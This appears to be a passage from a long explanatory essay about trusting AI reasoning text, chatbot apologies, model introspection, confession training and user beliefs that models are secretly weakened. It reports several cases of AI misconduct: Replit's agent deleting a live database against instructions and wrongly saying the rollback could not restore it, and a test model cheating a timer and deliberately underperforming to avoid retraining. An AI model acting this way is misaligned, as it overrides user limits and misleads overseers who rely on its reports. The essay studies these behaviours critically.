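Agreement between the reasoning text and the model's internal answer averaged 62%, ranging from 4% to 92% depending mostly on the type of problem. In 58% of the detected mismatches, the text continued while the internal answer barely changed. Replacing the text at these steps hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that much of it wasn't needed to reach the answer.

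A probability of 0.3 is a low threshold for counting a model as committed to an answer, particularly when a question has only two possible answers, although thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5 gave similar results. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect early commitment to a wrong one. People often suspect an answer before they have finished checking it, so deciding early doesn't by itself make the reasons false. But the finding does undermine reading the text as a timeline in which the answer forms where it appears.

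The length of the text is also an unreliable sign of a hard problem or careful work, though users may read it that way. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a small model that they trained on complex mazes and then gave a space with no walls. The path was trivial, yet the model often produced extremely long text, sometimes until it reached its length limit.

### How often ordinary questions expose a mismatch

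Many demonstrations of unfaithful reasoning text depend on researchers planting a hint or editing what the model writes. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for it without doing either. They gave 4,834 pairs of questions to 15 leading models from 2024 and 2025 and to one model that had only basic training. Each pair had the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", so the correct answer to one question was yes and to the other no.

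Gemini 2.5 Flash answered two questions about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. It should then have answered yes to the reverse question, but it argued that places on different continents can't be compared in this way and again answered no. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126. Each argument sounds reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that the model's tendency to say no preceded its reasons.

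The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors followed a general bias towards yes or no on similar questions. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, R1 on 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14% (seven pairs), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance on 0.04% (two pairs). Claude's rate rose slightly with a much longer allowance, because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer to questions it had previously declined to answer.

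The better models rarely contradicted themselves in this systematic way, which is evidence for a more favourable view, that reasoning text on ordinary questions is mostly faithful and informative. Consistent answers are necessary for faithfulness but don't prove it, as Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge. A model could answer both questions correctly from memory and then write a plausible comparison that played no part in either answer.

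The low rates are also compatible with the much higher ones Li and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A text can continue long after the model has settled on an answer and still give reasons that fit all the model's other answers. Arcuschin and colleagues' results therefore offer some reassurance that a model applies one rule to similar cases, but they are much less useful for working out which sentence led to the answer.

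### What readers find clear and what they accept

People may not find raw reasoning text easy to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had 100 people rate explanations of answers to questions about when events happened. A quarter of them saw R1's text, and the others saw a summary of it, an explanation based on it, or a correct derivation written by a program. Participants found R1's text the least clear and the most tiring to read, and rated their understanding of the model's reasoning at 3.5 out of 5, compared with about 4.6 for the summaries.

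The researchers also trained four smaller models on each kind of text. Three of them were most accurate when trained on R1's text, even though it was the hardest for people to read.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries from R1's text and had no other information about how R1 reached its answers, yet readers of the summaries felt they understood R1's reasoning better. The ratings measure how clear a text seems, and a summary can seem clearer by leaving out whatever makes the original confusing. This matters for users of commercial chatbots, who often see such summaries.

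In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such texts affect people's decisions. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, so that most could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each person judged eight of R1's answers, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each condition had 25 people.

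| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

R1's reasoning text made people more likely to accept right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it seems to have helped slightly. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion, repeated in Kambhampati and colleagues' position paper, that reasoning text makes people more likely to accept answers whether or not they are right. That conclusion fits the one-sided arguments better. Each figure rests on only about 100 judgements, and differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

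The study gives stronger evidence that participants misread persuasive arguments for an answer as accounts of how R1 had reached it. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own text. Another model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments after R1 had answered.

Finding the text helpful was also not a reliable sign that the answer was right. When participants said R1's text had helped them understand, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only half of all the answers in the study were right. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and their judgements were more accurate (67% correct, compared with 56%), so confusing text may be a useful warning.

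### Uses that do not depend on faithfulness

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that people stop looking for meaning in reasoning text and base their trust on checking the solution. They accept that some passages may make sense to people, but think this is accidental and likely to become rarer as training rewards only correct answers. Their advice is good for readers who can't judge the steps, but others may find that reading the text is the easiest way to check the solution. A proof is valid or invalid regardless of how its author thought of it, and so is a model's calculation of a restaurant bill.

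*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) provides some evidence that people can use reasoning text in this way. The researchers showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic tasks in six formats, including a bare answer, plain step-by-step text, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. They planted a single error in each of some of the texts for participants to find.

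Participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but they found errors better in the plain steps. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged correct text as wrong more often, and they trusted the text highly but were little inclined to check it. The planted errors were wrong calculations or false premises, which may be easier to find than the mistakes models make themselves. Even so, the result suggests that a tidy layout can make people feel they have checked an answer when they haven't.

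Reasoning text can also reveal that a model has misunderstood a request. If a chatbot's text about a museum's holiday hours refers to a museum of the same name in another city, the user has good reason to correct it and ask again. Hao and colleagues' experiment supports this use, since what appears in the text can change the answer. An omission is much less informative. If the text never mentions the public holiday, the user can't tell from it whether the model ignored the holiday or took it into account without mentioning it.

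## Taking a chatbot's apology or self-explanation as testimony

When people ask a chatbot to explain or apologise for something it did, they often take the reply as testimony, believing it because they assume the chatbot was there and ought to know. Three public incidents between July 2025 and January 2026 show how this reading arises and where it is mistaken.

### A deleted database that could be restored

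In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a company whose software writes and runs programs from instructions in plain English. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent called it "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when its queries returned nothing.

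LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces posts in which Lemkin wrote that the agent had also told him Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not recover the database. He tried the feature anyway, and it worked.

Some of what the agent wrote was true, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. But the claim about the rollback was false, which Masad explained by saying that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverses "any database changes". SFist (2025) stated the agent's panic as a fact in its headline, although nobody could check whether anything in the agent corresponded to panic, and a person writing such a message might well use the word. The frank confession may have made the false claim about the rollback more believable,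 because someone who has just admitted to a disaster seems to have no reason left to mislead.

Lemkin later told Fortune that all AIs "lie", and that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had understood this better. He had learned to predict more accurately how reliable such accounts are. But even in quotation marks, "lie" suggests that the agent knew the data could be restored, while Masad's explanation suggests that it didn't have that information and produced a plausible answer.

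### Grok's reasons for its own suspension

On August 11, 2025, the social media platform X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. When users asked Grok why, it gave conflicting answers. Gizmodo (2025) reported one reply that attributed the suspension to "inappropriate posts", one that attributed it to Grok's statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and one that denied any suspension. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* described other replies that cited technical bugs and wrong answers that users had reported. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

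The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) nevertheless gave one of Grok's explanations as the cause in its headline. That explanation was specific, and Grok supported it with references to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations and Amnesty International. But the references were about whether a genocide was taking place, not why X had suspended the account. X made that decision, so unless someone gave Grok a record of it, Grok could only suggest likely reasons. One of them may have been right, but users could not tell which from the replies.

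People noticed the contradictions because Grok replies publicly on X, where they could compare its answers to different users. Someone who asks the same question in a private chat sees only one answer, which may sound reasonable.

### An apology written on request

In the last days of 2025, users of X were getting Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to make them look nearly undressed. The London Economic reports that after Grok posted a sexualised image of two young girls, a user asked it to estimate their ages and explain the legal consequences. The user then asked for "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened" (Orland, 2026, *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*). Grok's reply expressed deep regret, called the image "a failure in safeguards" and added that xAI was reviewing the matter.

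Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok's reply included "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off." Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* notes that several users also had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a *Star Wars* character. In answer to a separate complaint on January 2, Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them".

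News outlets reported Grok's remorseful replies as statements. Reuters titled its story *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026). *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (Molloy, 2026) lists similar headlines from CNBC and Newsweek, and *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* (Lorenz, 2026) adds local NBC and CBS stations, among others. DW wrote that Grok "is searching for solutions". The web address of a Daily Beast story contains the words "X admits", which presents a chatbot's reply as an admission by the company.

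Headlines show how newsrooms presented the replies, not what each reporter believed. The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026) says in its second paragraph that a user had asked for the apology. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) puts "apology" in quotation marks and explains where it came from, but begins by saying that Grok "admitted" to making the images. Anyone who read only the headlines of such stories would have missed the explanation.

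Reporters also had little else to quote. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". The Canadian broadcaster CTV asked whether a spokesperson or the AI had written Grok's statement, and got the same reply. Lorenz quotes the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had some sympathy for reporters in this position.

The mistake was easier to make because xAI had published a real apology on Grok's own account in July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the company blamed a system update that had been active for 16 hours, and quoted the instructions responsible. The same account thus carried both company statements and automatic replies to anyone who asked. A careful reader could tell them apart, because xAI posted its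 apology as a series of separate posts, while the January apology was a reply to a user's request. But a screenshot can leave out the request, and "we've identified lapses" sounds like a company statement.

### The objections and the corrections

Orland objected mainly that Grok's reply depended on what the user had asked for, so the remorse was no more official than the defiance. Molloy argued that Grok can't apologise because it isn't sentient, and that the headlines misinformed readers by implying that someone at xAI had identified the problem and was dealing with it. Lorenz compared the coverage to quoting Google's search results as Google's response to a scandal. All three thought the coverage let xAI's managers avoid answering for their product.

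The point about sentience is the least useful of these, because it matters more whether the company authorised the statement or stood by it afterwards. An automated airport announcement can commit the airport even though the system isn't sentient. Even if Grok were sentient, it wouldn't automatically speak for xAI, just as an employee doesn't automatically speak for an employer.

On January 3, X's safety team issued the platform's first official response. It offered no apology and threatened to suspend users who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM* (2026; CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). The company was blaming users for what Grok's replies had blamed on the safeguards. X restricted image generation to paying users on January 8, six days after the post about "urgently fixing" the lapses, and tightened the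 rules further later that month. The New York Times (2026) reports that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between December 31 and January 8.

Grok's replies were right that such images existed. Reuters itself identified several sexualised images of children. The nonprofit AI Forensics analysed 20,000 of Grok's images and found that 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger (cited in Fortune, 2026). So readers who trusted the headlines were misled about the company, although they were right to believe that the images existed.

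Reuters replaced its story with *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), which leaves out Grok's statement and reports that Reuters itself counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis in a ten-minute period. The old headline remained in the story's web address and in the copy of the first version that the Canadian channel CP24 had published. Techdirt found most of the other outlets' headlines still online several days later. Less than five months before this coverage, Musk himself had pointed out that Grok did not know why X had suspended it.

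### What an apology does, and who makes it

A person who apologises usually admits to doing something, expresses regret and commits to acting differently. A chatbot's output can contain the words for all three, but readers have to judge each one separately.

| Statement | Admission | Regret | Commitment to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent, July 2025 | Right about the deletion, wrong about the rollback | Impossible to check | Only Replit could make changes, and Masad announced them |
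| Grok on its suspension, August 2025 | Several incompatible causes | Little or none | Some replies reported new safeguards, without confirmation from xAI |
| Grok's requested apology, around New Year 2026 | Right about the image, which the thread already discussed | Written on request, like the defiance | Reported a review that xAI had not confirmed |
| xAI's own apology, July 2025 | Named the faulty update | Expressed by the company | The company said it had removed the code, and the public could hold it to that |

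Grok's admission added little, since its details could have come from the image and the conversation about it. Similarly, a human witness who repeats what the questioner has just said gives no independent confirmation. Readers learn even less from a chatbot's statement of regret if the same system will express the opposite a few hours later. Nobody with the power to carry out the commitment had made it, since Grok could not rewrite its own safeguards and the user who asked for the apology had no authority over xAI.

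It may therefore be best to treat the January apology as text that a company's product generated at a user's request. The company is responsible for running a product that posts such things, but the posts are not the company's own statements. Companies could remove much of the confusion by publishing official statements from an account that never generates automatic replies.

### Why a model may not know what it did

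A chatbot can apologise for things that never happened. In new conversations, AI Weirdness, a blog about odd AI behaviour, asked ChatGPT to apologise for recommending a giraffe as chief executive and for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park. ChatGPT apologised for both, and reported that it was deploying robotic ducks to lead the dinosaurs away. It may have been playing along with a joke. But it also apologised for ordinary gardening advice about radishes that it had never given, explained the reasoning behind the advice, and promised to do better. These are a few conversations with one product, but they show that a detailed, plausible apology isn't evidence that the chatbot did what it apologises for.

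To explain a past action accurately, a model needs some trace of what caused it. If the user asks in the same conversation, the model can reread what it wrote and any record of the commands it ran. This may be how Replit's agent correctly reported the deletion. Some internal activity from its earlier processing may also still influence its answer. In a new conversation it has neither, unless the product has saved notes.

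Other causes do not appear in any conversation. After xAI removed the instructions it blamed for the antisemitic posts, the model could not have identified those instructions by examining itself, though it might have found xAI's announcement in a web search. Ordinary training does little to supply the missing information, because raters can tell whether an explanation sounds reasonable but rarely whether it is correct.

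People are also unreliable about their own motives. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research from the 1970s onwards in which people often invented explanations for their behaviour. A person's apology may therefore give the wrong reason too. But the person normally remembers the event, and other people can hold them to their promises.

### Evidence that models have some introspection

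Models do sometimes report correctly on their internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by planting something for the model to notice:

1. Record the model's internal activity when a prompt asks about a word such as "dust", and subtract the average activity for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents the word.
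2. Add this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detects an injected thought.
3. Count a success only if the model says yes and names the concept, and if it reports the injection before mentioning the word.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not produce more yes answers, so a general bias towards agreeing can't explain the result. But Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", and the model often added descriptions of how the thought felt, which Lindsey could not verify and suspects may be invented.

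Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to an apology. The researchers presented an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If the researchers had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the reply, it tended to say it had meant the word. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as the text. A model can also take responsibility for a word that someone else put there.

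Singh and colleagues doubt that such results show a model monitoring itself. A model might detect only that something is unusual and infer an injection because the prompt mentions one. To test this, they gave four open models additional trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without altering its internal activity. The models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude model Lindsey had used.

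They also re-examined studies in which models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own internal activity. In one, the labels reflected how strongly a model held to a learned fact when the prompt contradicted it. Google's Gemma 3 27B predicted one set of these labels with 48% accuracy, while a simple classifier given only the two names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%. This shows that success didn't require access to the model's internal activity, though not that the classifier was better at the task, since it had many more examples to learn from.

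A higher success rate doesn't show that a model has a broad ability to inspect its own reasoning either. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues altered a model's internal activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence it was. Guessing would give 11.1%. The open model OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time when the change came at the first layer of processing, but only 37.7% when an equally strong change came six layers later. A simple classifier could identify the sentence from the model's activity with 99.1% accuracy, and with 37.2% accuracy even before the model had any training. The alteration evidently leaves an obvious trace, which a model can find without a broad ability to inspect its reasoning.

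*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches the more favourable conclusion that leading models have privileged access to their own policies (how they tend to respond), though success on one task or by one model did not readily carry over to others. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept a minimal form of introspection in a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. They do not count a model's description of how it wrote a creative text as introspection. A user who asks "Why did you delete the database?" is requesting something closer to that description, so a model's success at finding planted disturbances is a weak reason to believe its answer.

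### Training a model to confess

Training might make the usual reading of an admission more accurate. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes what the company calls an early, proof-of-concept method for getting models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After answering, the model writes a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. The model keeps any reward its answer earned, even if it cheated. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers compare the confession to an "anonymous tip line" that the model can use to turn itself in.

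Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* reproduces part of an MIT Technology Review article on the results. The model confessed in 11 of 12 sets of tests that the researchers had designed to make it lie or cheat. Each set contained many tasks, so this figure doesn't give the share of individual violations that the model confessed to. In one test, it had to write code that solved a problem impossibly fast. It set the code's timer to zero, then explained this in its confession. In another, it learned that it would face retraining if it got more than half of ten simple sums right. It deliberately got five wrong and confessed to that too.

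The confession about the sums may not have required introspection, because the model could reread the plan it had written in its reasoning text. Most users would not mind where an accurate admission came from. But OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that models fail to confess honestly more often when they broke an instruction out of confusion than when they broke it intentionally. This limits the method in cases like Lemkin's, because an agent that wrongly believes a rollback is impossible doesn't know it has anything to confess.

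A confession of wrongdoing is easier to check than a clean report. Someone can check a confession that the model set a timer to zero by looking at the timer, but confirming a report of no violations requires checking the whole answer. One Slashdot commenter predicted that models would produce enough confessions to make users trust them by reflex, though users would never know whether the confessions were complete.

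Rewarding a chatbot for honest confessions doesn't show that it regrets anything or commit it to acting differently. For "I won't do it again" to be reliable, the product would have to store the correction and apply it in later conversations, or the company would have to change the system. Replit's promise to keep test and live databases separate was worth more to Lemkin than the agent's expressions of remorse, because the company could keep that promise and he could check whether it had.

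## The belief that a model has been secretly weakened

When a chatbot that used to work well starts making mistakes, many users conclude that the company has secretly weakened the model, or "nerfed" it, to save money. They base this on a series of replies rather than a single one. The belief combines a claim about quality with claims about the model and the company's motive, and any of these can be true without the others.

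### Complaints about Claude Code in early 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads, writes and runs code in a developer's project. Early in 2026, many developers complained that it abandoned tasks, ignored instructions and took shortcuts. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 session files, which contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning text and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). According to VentureBeat (2026), Laurenzo argued that since February Claude had reasoned less, stopped early more often, and begun to edit files without first reading the code around them.

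Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a February update had hidden the reasoning text from users without reducing the reasoning itself. If so, a measure based on visible text would show a drop in reasoning that never happened. But hidden text can't explain why Claude read fewer files before editing. Cherny also confirmed that Opus 4.6 had been setting its own amount of reasoning for each task since February 9, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, and that Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting in early March.

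On April 12, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models make things up, posted that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% and second place to 68.3% and tenth. The post spread widely as proof of nerfing. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had gone only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of the change seemed to come from one result that BridgeMind had not repeated. (Both 83.3% and 87.6% describe the earlier run, so they presumably use different measures.)

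Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, denied the accusation on April 11, writing that the company does not "degrade" its models to better serve demand. Users had some reason for doubt, because Shihipar had announced on March 26 that they would reach their session limits sooner at peak hours, "to manage growing demand for Claude". About 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. The new limits did not weaken the model, but they showed that Anthropic was short of capacity.

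### Three changes to the product

On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning text deleted at every turn after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices, usage limits reached sooner |
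| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

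Anthropic meant the second change to shorten the wait when users returned to an old session. Its servers keep a processed copy of a conversation, called a cache, so that they don't have to reprocess it at every turn, but they delete the copy after a period of inactivity. Someone who came back after an hour would have to wait for the servers to reprocess everything, so Anthropic had the program drop old reasoning text once at that point. A bug made it do so at every later turn as well. Claude could continue, but with less and less record of its reasons for what it had done, as if someone kept wiping notes off the whiteboard in Levy and colleagues' comparison. The deletions also made the cached copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits so quickly.

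Whether someone ran into this bug depended on how they worked. In a blog note also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) estimated spending more time in sessions left idle for over an hour than in new ones. A developer who finished each session in one sitting would never have seen the problem.

The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in the final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, both Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower on one of them when given the instruction. Writing less may have caused the drop, since Hao and colleagues' experiments with reasoning text showed that what a model writes can affect what it does next. Anthropic does not say whether it did.

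### How much of the belief was right

Users were right that quality had fallen, but it is unclear by how much. One viral post put the drop at 67%, and the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality. Neither figure measures the same thing as Anthropic's 3%.

According to Anthropic, users were wrong to think that the model itself had changed. Developers who reached the same models through the API, the interface that other companies' programs use, were unaffected. The distinction affects what users should do, because raising the effort setting or starting a new session could get around the first two problems but would not restore a weakened model.

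The changes were only partly secret. Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting in its list of updates and in a message inside the program, though many users complained that it had not publicized the change enough, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026). Anthropic had not announced the bug, because nobody there knew about it.

The claim about motive remains unproven. Its strongest version came from a Hacker News commenter who claimed to have written the GitHub report. The commenter said that Anthropic varied the model's reasoning with server load and hid the reasoning text so that no one would notice. Session logs can show that Claude reasoned less, but not why. Lower effort saves computing power, and Anthropic admitted that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. But long delays and complaints about heavy token use would also be good reasons to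 lower effort. The caching bug doesn't fit the theory well, because it made the servers repeat work.

The postmortem does not account for everything users reported. Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes. Cherny (posting as bcherny) read five transcripts from another user and found that effort had been high throughout, but that Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, which is not among the three causes. Some people on Hacker News also reported a decline when they used Claude through other companies' programs. Either those programs had a problem that Anthropic didn't identify, or these users were mistaken about the decline.

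By Anthropic's account, none of the three changes was active between April 10 and April 16, when BridgeMind's post appeared and the press took up the story. Some users may still have had an older version of the program, though. The April 7 update list mentions the higher default effort only for certain kinds of account, including business ones, so other subscribers may have stayed on medium effort for longer.

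Many users did not accept the postmortem as the whole story. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that speculation about a shortage of computing power continued, and quotes one user who did not trust that Anthropic had fixed everything. People who expect concealment can explain a denial as a lie and an admission as only part of the truth. Similarly, one of Tullio and colleagues' office workers could explain any colour on the door by assuming the manager had forgotten to change it. Still, distrust was reasonable in this case, because Anthropic had first implied that users were largely to blame, then implied that the changes were for their benefit, and only later acknowledged that it had made mistakes.

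### The bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic had faced the same accusation eight months earlier, and then too the users were right that something was wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models:

- From August 5, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on August 29 sent many more the wrong way, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
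- From August 25, a faulty setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- Another update that week exposed a fault in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips. It sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some were affected repeatedly, because a conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. One developer could therefore get poor responses all afternoon while a colleague with the same subscription noticed nothing, and both would describe their experience accurately.

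Anthropic said that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Its engineers took weeks to find the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still did well on their tests. Privacy rules also limited which conversations they could read. In both 2025 and 2026, the company at first had trouble telling the reports apart from the usual complaints, and it says users' specific examples helped it find the causes.

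### GPT-4 and the winter break

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. After Thanksgiving, some noticed it refusing to complete tasks. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, OpenAI replied that this "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix. One popular guess was that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people do less work in December, and was imitating them.

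Users could test this guess, unlike guesses about a company's motive. The developer Rob Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task many times, with an instruction that set the date in either May or December. Willison records that the 477 replies for May averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 for December averaged 4,086. A t-test, which compares two averages, put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 0.0000003.

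Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the reply lengths did not follow the bell curve that the t-test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that a more suitable test showed no significant difference. With nearly 500 replies in each group, a departure from that curve alone seldom distorts a t-test this much. More seriously, Arawjo could not reproduce the result and thought the difference too small for users to notice, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*.

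Lynch's figures support the point about size, since they imply that reply lengths typically varied by about 630 characters around the average, three times the difference between the May and December averages. If the distribution of lengths was roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen December reply would be shorter than a randomly chosen May reply only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the date made no difference. A 5% reduction in length is also a poor explanation for refusals to finish a task. Because Lynch tested the model through the API, the experiment could not detect a change in ChatGPT itself.

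The complaints may still have had a real cause. In July 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had become significantly worse over time in some cases, according to CIO Dive. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy", but Fortune (2024) found Reddit users still debating whether older versions had been better or had only seemed better because they were new.

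### What Reddit users write after a release

The belief is common enough to measure. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to sort the posts by attitude and theme, then compared posts from equal periods before and after each release. One theme covered users who noticed a drop in a model's quality, speed or reliability.

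| Release | Days compared on each side | Change in share of posts about a decline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | +9.3 points |
| Claude 4.1 | 55 | +6.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 104 | +5.6 points |

These increases occurred in different circumstances. OpenAI had openly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users were comparing the new model with one they had lost. Complaints about Gemini 2.5 often referred to a version that Google introduced six weeks after the release. The bugs of August 2025 occurred after the release of Claude 4.1, so some of the users who complained in that period were describing a real fault.

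Some users had expected Anthropic to weaken the model. When Claude 4.1 came out, one advised others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic would "quietly make it worse in a few weeks" (the researchers reworded posts slightly to protect privacy). A few weeks later, Claude did get worse. To someone who held this theory, the decline would have seemed to confirm the prediction, even though Anthropic attributed it to bugs rather than a plan to weaken the model.

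The study also offers evidence on whether people simply get used to a model and start to notice its flaws. During the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, negative posts about OpenAI's models rose steadily and positive ones fell, which is consistent with this explanation. But between late 2023 and late 2025, the share of negative posts about Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27%, and the release of Claude 4 reduced it by 10.5 points. Rising expectations may contribute to complaints, but they can't be the main influence on posts about every model.

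Reddit posts come from unusually engaged users, and the researchers counted posts rather than people. Their method may also have distorted the changes in themes, because they divided the posts into 365 batches and checked each post only for themes found in its own batch. A theme could therefore seem to grow because more batches happened to include it.

### Better models that serve a user worse

A user can also get worse results from a model that has improved. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its predictions about elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor no longer checks its predictions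 about them.

To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score. For an old model *h*₁ and a new model *h*₂, it is

C(*h*₁, *h*₂) = Σₓ A(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) × A(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)) / Σₓ A(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)),

where A is 1 if the model's answer to case *x* is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right.

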